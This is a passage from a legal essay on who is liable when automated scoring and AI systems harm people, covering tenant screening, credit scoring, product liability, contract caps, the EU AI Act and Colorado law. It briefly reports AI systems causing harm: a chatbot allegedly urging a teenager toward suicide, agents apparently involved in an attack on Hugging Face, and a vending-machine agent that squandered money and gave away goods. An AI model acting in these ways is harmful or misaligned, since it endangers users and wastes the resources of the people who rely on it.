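She also relied on *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the leading case on "cat's paw" liability. In that case, a biased supervisor made false complaints about an employee, and a more senior manager believed them and fired the employee. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could still be liable, because a later decision by someone else does not automatically break the causal link between the supervisor's bias and the firing. In the Second Circuit's view, that rule applies when the decision-maker is a mere conduit for another person's bias, but WinnResidential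 was applying its own policy to accurate information.

The trial judge said that no landlord using CrimSAFE "could reasonably believe that CoreLogic makes housing decisions for them". WinnResidential's answer to the commission suggests that it came close to believing this. The court was still right about CoreLogic, because WinnResidential had declined to look at the result of its own instructions. That conclusion might have been harder to reach if WinnResidential had never adjusted the settings. This Act did not allow Arroyo to use the foreseeability approach that helped the plaintiffs against Michigan's contractors.

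CoreLogic didn't give her an explanation either. It first asked for a power of attorney, which her son lacked the legal capacity to give, and then for a copy of her conservatorship certificate with a visible seal. The trial judge awarded her $1,000 plus punitive damages for the months when she could not have met CoreLogic's demand. The appeals court reversed that award too because no copy she sent ever showed the seal, so any compensation she received came from the landlord.

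### SafeRent, and whether the rulings conflict

After CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions changed its name to SafeRent Solutions, it faced another lawsuit, in Massachusetts, over a different product. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, had applied for an apartment in 2021, and SafeRent's software gave her a score too low for approval. She sent references to show that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years, but the management company told her it could not override the result.

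In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, the plaintiffs alleged that SafeRent's score for rental applicants counted credit history and debts unrelated to rent but ignored vouchers, which typically pay most of a tenant's rent. They said this disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent replied that landlords make the decisions. In 2023, Judge Angel Kelley allowed the Fair Housing Act claims to continue. SafeRent settled the next year for about $2.3 million, including legal fees, and agreed for five years not to score applicants with vouchers unless outside experts had validated the score. It admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

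| | Workday | CrimSAFE | SafeRent Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the criteria | Largely Workday, according to the plaintiffs | The landlord | SafeRent, according to the plaintiffs |
| What the customer received | Recommendations and automatic rejections, according to the plaintiffs | Records that matched its own filters | A score and a recommendation |
| What a judge had to go on | Allegations | Evidence from a ten-day trial | Allegations |
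| Outcome | Undecided | The vendor won | Settlement |

The results in *Mobley* and *CoreLogic* differ mostly because of the facts. CrimSAFE is much like Lin's spreadsheet, because the landlord supplied the rule and the software applied it. If Mobley is right, Workday's software supplies the rule as well. The rulings also settle different issues. Lin decided that the employment laws can cover a vendor, and the Second Circuit agreed that the housing law can. But on causation, Lin has found only that Mobley alleged enough to try to prove it, whereas the Second Circuit was reviewing findings made after a trial.

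Workday will probably use the first-step rule, because its customers also choose settings and can hire whomever they like. In the earlier example, that argument is strong for the 80 applicants the recruiter considered but weak for the 840 whose files she never opened, since nothing happened to their applications after the software rejected them. The contested cases are those in between, where a recruiter clicks through recommendations without thinking. Chang would not count her click as a decision and cites *Staub* in support, but Arroyo relied on *Staub* in much the same way and lost. The most serious omission in Chang's essay is the *CoreLogic* decision, which was issued seven months before the essay appeared.

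Vendors will also have noticed why CoreLogic won. A company that wants the same protection can give its customers more settings and add a notice that the decision is theirs. This would be an improvement if customers used the settings. If they accept the defaults and ignore the notice, a court that counts the choices they could have made would be rewarding the vendor for changing little more than its paperwork.

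### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

European data protection law applies more directly to scoring companies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. Exceptions apply when the person explicitly consents, when a contract requires such a decision, or when a statute authorises it. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which generally include the chance to have a human reconsider the decision.

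A bank refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, sent it a poor score for her. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only gave information to its customers, such as the bank, and that they made the decisions.

The EU Court of Justice rejected this defence in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores. The judges' main reason was the gap that worried Lin. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

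When a customer relies heavily on a score, the EU court therefore treats the scoring company as having made the decision. Under the Second Circuit's rule, the customer's formal power to decide can protect the scoring company from liability even then. The two courts might still agree about CrimSAFE, since a European court could well find that the landlord made the automated decision by writing the criteria. They would probably disagree about SafeRent's score. The European approach has its own weakness, because a lender can say that the score is only one of several things it considers. After the judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its customers did not treat its score as the sole deciding factor.

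A second case, C-203/22, dealt with what the explanation must contain. An Austrian woman could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to know which of her data the company had used and how, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a list of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see.

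This requires a vendor to disclose more than the score, but not to publish its code. It also puts the duty on the company that has the information. The ruling does not by itself get anyone a phone contract or compensation. But Mary Louis would have learned from such an explanation whether she would have got the apartment if her voucher had been counted.

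## Product liability: responsibility moved to the maker

Even a full explanation would not have compensated Mary Louis for the apartment she was refused. Product liability makes the maker of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, often without proof that the maker was careless. This helps when every company in a chain claims ignorance, because the injured person can sue any business that made or sold the product and leave the companies to argue over who should have known what. However, judges developed product liability for cases such as exploding bottles and unguarded machines, and it mostly covers physical injury and property damage.

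The county's fraud score caused only financial losses, so an example involving physical injury better shows how these rules work. Suppose the same integrator sells hospitals a product that uses the same developer's document reader to schedule medication from scanned letters. A specialist's letter tells the hospital to restart a patient's blood thinner on 3/4, and the document reader again misreads March 4 as April 3. The patient goes 30 days without the drug and has a stroke.

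### Three kinds of defect

The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 summary of American law, distinguishes three kinds of defect.

| Defect | What makes the product defective | Whether knowledge matters | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | This copy departs from the intended design | No, even if the maker took every possible care | One hospital receives a corrupted copy of the model |
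| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Yes, because the risk must have been foreseeable | The reader guesses at ambiguous dates instead of asking |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Yes, for the same reason | Nobody tells hospital staff that the reader confuses days and months |

Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, but these are rare in software because every copy is normally identical. The patient's lawyer could argue that any misread date is a manufacturing defect because it departs from what the developer intended. But if every copy makes the same mistake, a court would probably call it a design defect.

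Under a California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, the patient has to show that the design was a substantial factor in his stroke. The maker then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, taking into account how serious and likely the harm was and what a safer design would have cost. Suppose the patient's expert says the reader should stop and ask about every ambiguous date. A date is ambiguous if its day and month are different numbers and both are 12 or lower, which is true of 132 days a year (12 times 12, minus the 12 days on which the numbers match). The integrator would reply that this design would interrupt staff for about 36 percent of dates, and that staff would soon click through without reading. The expert might then suggest asking only about drugs that are dangerous to delay. Comparing designs in this way is much like asking what a careful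 engineer would have done, and Ramakrishnan considers the test close to negligence.

Some states also ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, a test that depends less on what the maker could have known. Where knowledge does matter, constructive knowledge, meaning what the maker should have known, is enough. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), the California Supreme Court limited the duty to warn to risks that were "known or knowable" to science at the time. A developer therefore gains no legal protection by never testing its reader on dates.

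### Four rules that move liability along the chain

The maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective. If the component was sound, its maker is liable only if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and the combination caused the defect. A document reader that misreads an occasional date may be good enough for digitising old archives but unsafe for scheduling drugs. If the developer sold the reader through a standard web interface and did not know about the hospital product, this rule probably protects the developer and leaves the integrator to face the claim. If the developer's engineers helped adapt the reader to medication letters, the patient can sue the developer too. Unfortunately, this gives developers a reason to avoid customers who need help building a safe product.

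A different rule determines who must receive a warning. The maker of a prescription drug can usually warn the doctor instead of the patient, and courts have extended similar reasoning to suppliers that sell materials to expert buyers. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that such a supplier must actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to pass the warning on. Suppose the developer's documentation explains that the reader confuses day-first and month-first dates. If the integrator has competent engineers, the developer has probably done enough, even if no nurse ever sees the warning. It would be harder to justify relying on a two-person firm that plainly had not read the documentation. The rule gives developers a reason to disclose what they know, and it prevents the integrator from claiming that it wasn't told. But it is a defense only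 to the claim about warnings, so the patient can still argue that the design was defective.

Changes made after the sale can also shield the maker from liability. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the injury that followed. The same court qualified this in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where the owner of a meat grinder had removed its guard. It held that the manufacturer might still have had a duty to warn people against using the grinder without the guard.

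Now suppose the developer's reader handled American dates correctly until the integrator fine-tuned it on letters from British hospitals, where 3/4 does mean April 3. The developer has a good defence to the design claim. The patient could still argue, following *Liriano*, that the developer should have warned customers that training on foreign documents might change how the model reads dates. If someone kept the original model, an expert can easily find out who caused the error by running the same letter through both versions. Without the original, the two companies can keep blaming each other.

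A maker can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the product. In most American states this defense follows from the requirement that the risk be foreseeable, so it can defeat design and warning claims but not manufacturing defect claims. The defense would not help a developer whose own tests had shown the date errors, or one that could have found them by testing a few hundred sample letters.

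### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* settles by statute much of what American courts are still deciding case by case. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products first marketed on or after December 9, 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", left products launched that day under neither law until a correction in May 2026.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, specifically include AI systems, whether customers install them or use them through the cloud. A company is a manufacturer if it develops a product or sells someone else's under its own name. An organisation that develops a product for its own use can also count as a manufacturer, and the recitals treat some publicly funded services as commercial activity,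 so a public hospital that wrote its own scheduler might be liable as its maker. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. If this exemption covered the document reader, only the integrator would be liable for the reader's defects in the product the integrator sold.

Under the 1985 law, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. The new Directive removes that defence for software the maker still controls, which includes any software it can supply updates for. A developer that hosts its model and revises it every month is therefore liable for a bad update, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

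If both companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either. The integrator is liable for defective components it built in. The developer can defend itself by proving that the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the integrator's instructions, much as under the American component rule. But there is no equivalent of the rule about expert buyers, because under the recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The companies owe the patient the same amount even if a nurse should have noticed the wrong date, and a contract cannot limit his claim.

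A company becomes a manufacturer itself if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then sells it or puts it into service. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. The EU AI Act has its own rule on modification. Fine-tuning the reader on British letters might count as a substantial modification. But a product stays under the developer's control if the developer authorised the change, so a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service may remain liable alongside the integrator.

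### Proving a defect without understanding the model

The patient normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, such as the letter, the schedule and his medical records, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile for the purpose. The court can also require the company to present this evidence in an understandable form. Judges must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can restrict access to trade secrets.

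The court presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in ordinary use

Under the recitals, missing logs count as a breach of a safety rule if the law required the product to keep them. A lost version history could defeat an American negligence claim, but here it could help the patient.

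Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. Under the recitals of the European Union's directive, the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove. The company can rebut each presumption, but it may struggle to if it cannot explain its own model.

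Claimants will still be unable to get some evidence. The recitals protect legal privilege, so a company that ran its tests through lawyers, as Workday did, might keep those tests secret in Europe too. Disclosure under the Directive also applies only to the parties in the case. If the patient sues only the integrator, whether he can get the developer's records depends on national law.

A company can still defend itself by arguing that a defect was undiscoverable, but it has to prove that the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone could not have revealed the defect, so its own ignorance is irrelevant. The test also covers the time when the product was under the maker's control, so a flaw that nobody could have found in January may stop being excusable when a researcher publishes it in June.

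It is unclear how this defence applies to large AI models. They are known to behave unexpectedly at times, but nobody can list all the ways in advance, so a developer could say that a particular failure was undiscoverable. However, under the recitals, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. Recitals guide judges but do not override the articles, which contain the defence. If courts accept the defence whenever a specific failure was new, developers of the least understood models will get the most protection.

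### Late national laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Member states must have national laws implementing the Directive in force by December 9, 2026, and many will be late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that in June Hungary was the only country to have adopted such a law. Lithuania and Croatia soon followed, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* counted twelve other countries with draft laws and seven at an early stage. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Germany published its new act on October 27, but the Austrian parliament still had no government bill on December 4.

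National laws may not be stricter or more lenient than the Directive except where it allows a choice. One such choice is whether makers can avoid liability for defects that were undiscoverable. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* describes a German bill that keeps this defence except for genetic engineering products.

The delay matters because an EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If a country has not passed a law implementing the Directive, a patient there cannot enforce it against the integrator, although judges must interpret existing law to match it as far as they can. Since *Francovich* (1991), people can sometimes claim compensation from a state that failed to implement a directive on time, so the patient might have a claim against the government even though it had nothing to do with the software.

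In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. It would have covered any kind of damage that national law recognised, which could include discrimination and, in some countries, purely financial loss. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made the benefit recipient's case easier to prove if national law already gave her a right to her $2,500, but it would not have created that right.

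### Whether American courts treat AI as a product

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, which runs the service, and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The component rule can therefore apply to a developer whose models are used in another company's service.

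*Garcia* was only a ruling on whether the claims could proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals court ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product, and two 2023 California rulings about social media. In the California rulings, a federal judge treated some platform features as products, while a state judge held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims.

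Even if an AI model is a product, American product liability applies only to a company that sells or otherwise distributes it. Ramakrishnan lists developers that would not be covered: one that stores a dangerous model so carelessly that an employee steals it, one that lends a model to a compromised tester, and one that uses a model only inside its own business. A developer that releases a model openly without a commercial motive would almost certainly not be covered either. Negligence law can cover all of these cases.

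This is one reason California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face offers little guidance on dividing liability between developers and deployers. OpenAI was allegedly testing the agents itself, so it was both developer and deployer, and nobody had bought them. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) report in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the state also accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about safety. That accusation, like the one about poor monitoring, concerns the company's conduct more than a defect in something it sold.

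### Ramakrishnan's malfunction proposal

Ramakrishnan also thinks the idea of a design defect fits AI models badly. A developer writes a model's standing instructions, but an automated search during training finds the model's internal settings. Often the complaint is that the developer tested too little, or that its staff failed to notice someone misusing the model. In those cases, asking jurors to compare the model with "an alternative design" distracts them from what the developer did.

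Ramakrishnan would rather adapt negligence law. An injured person must now produce evidence that the developer was careless, which usually requires an expert. Many of the best-qualified experts used to work for the developers, own shares in them, or depend on them for access to their models. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, evidence that the model clearly malfunctioned would be enough to get the case to a jury, which could infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. Courts already allow this inference for the kinds of accident that ordinarily result from negligence, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In the classic case, from 1863, a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse onto a man in the street.

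Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction. The first is behavior that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, and the second is a violation of a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that urges a user to commit suicide meets both. The misread date meets only the second, since a hospital can expect a scheduling program not to move a treatment by a month.

This would help the patient less than the European presumption, under which the company would have to disprove the defect once he showed an obvious malfunction. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, his case would reach the jury, but he would still have to persuade it. The proposal also works better against a single developer than against a chain of companies. The wrong date suggests that somebody was careless, but it doesn't show whether the developer trained the reader badly or the integrator left out a check.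 A judge who lets jurors draw the inference against both has to accept that one of them may have done nothing wrong.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and products that were defective and unreasonably dangerous. A deployer would be liable as a developer mainly if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also bar developers from using contracts to waive people's rights under it or to unreasonably limit their own liability.

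The bill has only these two roles, so a court would have to decide which one fits the integrator. The integrator would probably count as the developer of the finished scheduler or fraud score, and the company that made the document reader as the developer of a separate product inside it.

This division makes sense for a hospital that follows the instructions and cannot see inside the software. It works badly for the county, which used the fraud score as intended but failed to open the files. Because that is neither a modification nor a misuse, the bill would not make the county liable for the one mistake it could easily have avoided, though other laws still could. A deployer that altered the product to make it safer would also risk taking on a developer's liability.

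### Why lost benefits, homes and jobs fall outside

Under the European Union's Directive, people can claim compensation only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. The recitals exclude purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination unless one of these harms also occurs. American product liability also generally requires injury or damage to property.

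| Harm | EU Directive | American product liability |
|---|---|---|
| A stroke after late medication | Covered | Covered, if the software is a product |
| Family photos deleted by a faulty update | Covered, if restoring them costs money | Uncertain |
| $2,500 of benefits wrongly stopped | Not covered | Not covered |
| A home or job refused because of a score | Not covered | Not covered |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. They will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money.

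The distinction can produce strange results. Suppose the benefit recipient has diabetes, cannot afford insulin after the county stops her payments, and is hospitalized. In Europe, the Directive covers this kind of harm, including the resulting medical bills and lost wages. If a court accepted that a fraud score can be unsafe and that this one made her ill, she could recover those costs but not the $2,500 whose loss caused the illness. Disabled people in Arkansas who went without food after the algorithm cut their care might have made a similar argument.

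The AI LEAD Act may go further, because its definition of harm appears to include financial injury. If so, and if Congress passed the Act, the recipient could sue the developer and the integrator for the $2,500 itself.

### Whether to widen product liability

Product liability traditionally excludes financial loss because buyers can protect themselves by contract. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), ship operators sued over turbines that had damaged only themselves, and the US Supreme Court told the operators to rely on their warranties. This is sensible for companies chartering oil tankers, but the benefit recipient bought nothing from the integrator and had no chance to negotiate. She also knows less about the software than anyone else involved. The European Union eases the burden of proof for people with physical injuries mainly because they face the same disadvantage.

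Courts also worry that liability for financial loss would have no natural limit. If the recipient cannot pay her rent, her landlord loses money, and so may the landlord's bank. Lawmakers could set a limit by allowing claims only from the people the system scored. In the county's case that means 800 people, and the county has records of what each of them lost.

The cost to developers is a more serious problem. Suppose the developer charges one cent a page, and the county has the software read 12 pay stubs a year for each of its 50,000 recipients. The developer would earn $6,000 a year and could owe $2 million, more than 300 times as much. It would either raise its price steeply or refuse to let anyone use the software for benefits. The integrator is the better company to sue because it chose to turn date mismatches into accusations of fraud.

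Ramakrishnan also warns that strict liability in general can discourage companies from gathering evidence about their products. A company's own safety tests can help claimants prove that its product caused their harm, and can expose it to punitive damages if it knew of the danger. Such evidence can cost a company more under strict liability, so it may test less or choose a form of release that leaves fewer records. For example, a developer that hosts a model can log what people do with it, while one that publishes the model for download usually cannot. This complicates the earlier calculation in which liability without knowledge made the county's audit worthwhile. The audit is worthwhile only if the liability it avoids by preventing harm exceeds the liability it adds by creating evidence for claimants. The Directive's presumptions reduce the problem, because a company that keeps no evidence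 may find it harder to rebut them.

Ramakrishnan's proposed wider duty of care for financial loss would require developers to take reasonable care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs, such as fraud, if a person did them. He points out that many developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour, and that a developer is closer to the misconduct than an ordinary employer because it made the agent. He also relies on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who had cheated them. But a clerk who misreads a date commits no crime or intentional wrong, so this duty would not help the 800 recipients either.

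The case for widening product liability is strongest for benefits, because the law fixes what each recipient should have received. A court can compare that amount with what the county paid without deciding how a perfect fraud score would look. The case is harder to make for housing and jobs. An accurate screening report can still lead to an unfair refusal of housing, as CrimSAFE's did, and an applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejected might not have got the job anyway. Under strict liability, the applicant would not need to prove carelessness, but she would still have to show that the software was defective and that she would otherwise have been hired.

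## Contracts and statutes that divide oversight in advance

Courts apply negligence and product liability after someone is harmed. Long before that, the developer, the integrator and the county will have signed contracts that settle who checks the software and who pays if it is wrong. Some governments now require part of this division of responsibility by law.

### Disclaimers, liability caps and bans on testing

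Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised in the business terms it published in 2025 that its models' output would be accurate, and both left customers to judge whether a person should review it. Both limited their liability, with some exceptions, to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Both also agreed to indemnify customers, meaning to cover their losses, but this mainly applied to claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property and would not have helped a customer that wrongly stopped people's benefits.

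OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 also barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as housing, employment, credit and essential government services. The rule is sensible, and it gives OpenAI a defence if a customer skips the review, because that customer has broken the contract.

Such terms seem to be typical. TermScout, a company that compares commercial contracts, found that 88 percent of AI vendors capped their own liability and only 38 percent capped the customer's, according to figures that Stanford's CodeX centre published in 2025. A large customer can often negotiate better terms, but a county may not have the lawyers to try. *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (Edwards et al., 2024), a study of the terms of generative AI services, concludes that providers present themselves as neutral platforms and leave most of the legal risk with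 users.

Some software licences also forbid customers to publish test results. Engineers call this a DeWitt clause, after a computer scientist whose unflattering tests of Oracle's database in the 1980s reportedly led the company to adopt one. In 2003 a New York court stopped the security company Network Associates from using a similar clause that also covered reviews, because its wording was deceptive. A county bound by a DeWitt clause could not warn other counties if it discovered that the fraud score misreads dates.

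### How a cap divides the county's $2 million

Suppose a court orders the county to repay the full $2 million. The county pays the integrator $300,000 a year, and the contract caps the integrator's liability at one year's fees. If the county proves that the integrator broke the contract, it recovers $300,000 and bears the other $1.7 million. The integrator then seeks compensation from the developer, which charges one cent a page, earns $6,000 a year from the county's pay stubs, and has its own liability cap.

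| Party | Recovers from its supplier | Bears in the end | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| County | $300,000 | $1,700,000 | 85% |
| Integrator | $6,000 | $294,000 | 14.7% |
| Developer | Nothing | $6,000 | 0.3% |

These shares follow the prices the companies charged and have little to do with who could have prevented the loss. That is defensible for the developer, which never agreed to cover losses from fraud accusations for a cent a page, but harder to defend for the integrator, which wrote the rule that produced the accusations.

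The cap also affects who has a reason to test. In the earlier example, an audit and any repair cost an expected $130,000, and there was a 20 percent chance of a flaw that would cause $2 million of harm. With a $300,000 cap, the integrator's expected loss without an audit is only $60,000, so it saves money by not auditing. The cap would have to exceed $650,000 before an audit paid for itself. The county bears the other $340,000 of expected loss, so it has good reason to order an audit. But if the contract also forbids the county to test the software, only the integrator can look for the flaw, and it has no financial reason to do so.

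None of this binds the recipient, who signed nothing. If she has a valid claim against the integrator, she can recover her full $2,500, and so can the other 799, whatever the integrator's cap. Her difficulty is finding a claim that covers purely financial loss. If the county had promised an indemnity, the integrator might then ask the county to reimburse it. US federal agencies generally cannot promise open-ended indemnities, because the law forbids them to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. A standard federal clause makes such promises unenforceable when they appear in a vendor's online terms.

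A contract can still hurt an outsider by putting evidence out of her reach, as Workday's did with the applicants' records in *Mobley*.

### Audit rights and the excuse of ignorance

Public buyers can ask for better terms. In 2018, Amsterdam wrote standard clauses for buying algorithms. A network of buyers supported by the European Commission later turned them into model clauses for the whole EU and updated those in 2025. Under these clauses, the supplier must keep logs, help the public body explain individual decisions, and submit to audits.

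If the county has such clauses, it can hardly plead that it had no way to find out about the misread dates, and constructive knowledge is easier to prove because it had a contractual right to inquire. A cautious lawyer who therefore advised the county not to ask for audit rights would be giving bad advice, because a court can also ask why a careful agency didn't reserve the right to test a system that decides whether people can pay their rent.

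An audit right is also of little use without a budget. The county needs $100,000 for the audit and someone who can interpret the result, and agencies often outsource because they have neither. A clause requiring the integrator to keep a version log costs almost nothing and would preserve evidence that recipients need.

### The EU AI Act's providers and deployers

The EU AI Act requires a minimum of these duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Those systems include ones that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, so a European version of the county's fraud score would qualify. The integrator would normally be the "provider", the Act's term for the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the county would be the deployer.

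The provider must manage the system's risks, test its accuracy and build in automatic logging. It must also design the system so that deployers can interpret the output, and supply instructions that disclose the expected accuracy, known limitations and foreseeable risks. An integrator that knew its document reader confused days and months would have to tell the county.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Some oversight measures belong in the software, such as showing the pay stub beside the score. The provider can leave others to the deployer but must identify them first.

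Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it finds a serious risk, it must tell the provider and suspend use. So if a run of successful appeals pointed to such a risk, the county would have to report them, and the integrator would then know about them too.

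Article 25 prevents a company from escaping the provider's duties by calling itself something else. A deployer or integrator becomes the provider in any of three situations:

- it puts its own name on a high-risk system, though a contract can allocate the duties differently
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system
- it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk

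If the county dropped the integrator and asked a general-purpose chatbot which recipients looked fraudulent, the county would become the provider and take on all the design and testing duties. The chatbot's original provider would have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A component supplier must also agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access it will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

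None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the fraud score and on August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. Systems already on the market when the duties start have a grace period.

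Some of the Act's assumptions may be out of date by then. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and separate human roles, and that AI agents fit none of this well. Its example is a version of Anthropic's Claude that ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. The agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The failure built up over many steps, so a person checking outputs one at a time could easily have approved most of them. The provider's instructions would not have helped much either, because they cover foreseeable risks and nobody would have foreseen an order for live fish.

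### Colorado's narrower replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad AI statute in the United States in 2024, then repealed and replaced it before it took effect. The old law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to manage risks and assess the systems' impact. The new law drops those duties and relies mostly on documents, notices and a right to human review, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains.

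Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions from January 1, 2027 in areas including jobs, housing, lending and public benefits. A developer must tell deployers about its system's intended uses and its known limitations and risks. If the system materially influences a decision against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask for wrong data to be corrected and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", for a human to reconsider the decision. Using an automated system is not a defence to liability under any other law.

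The statute still exempts some companies because they don't know how their products are used. A company does not count as a developer if its component ends up in a decision system "without the actual knowledge" of the company, so the maker of the document reader has no developer duties as long as it doesn't know about the fraud score. Draft rules in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would require an integrator to obtain the upstream developer's documentation and pass it on to customers that configure the product further. That is a good rule, but an exempt upstream company has no duty to write the documentation.

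The drafts are stricter with deployers. Under the August version, a deployer that cannot explain how the system influenced its decision does not comply with the law. The federal credit regulator took a similar position on lenders in a circular it later withdrew. A revision in October presumed that a deployer knows where its vendor's data came from. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that deployers with complicated supply chains cannot trace every source. The objection is reasonable for data brokers several steps back, but a deployer can ask its own vendor for a list of sources before signing a contract, and the presumption gives it a reason to do so.

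Crenshaw also objects to a presumption that a system materially influenced a decision if a reviewer saw its output and the decision matched it. He says this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate system. That is true, but the applicant cannot know how the reviewer reached her view, while the company can rebut the presumption with evidence that she independently looked at substantial information. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two other groups in asking for stronger rules at the same October hearing.

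In discrimination cases, the statute divides liability between developer and deployer in proportion to their fault. Suppose a rejected tenant wins $100,000 and the court finds the developer 70 percent at fault and the landlord 30 percent. If the developer is bankrupt, the tenant collects only $30,000 unless some other law lets her claim the whole sum from the landlord, as the EU's Product Liability Directive does for physical injuries. The developer is not liable under this part of the statute if the landlord used the system in a way the developer never intended or documented.

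The statute also voids any contract clause that shifts a developer's or deployer's liability for its own discrimination to the other, though both can still insure against it. This restricts contracts more directly than anything in the AI Act's division of roles. It covers only discrimination, so the integrator's $300,000 cap would still apply in the benefits case.

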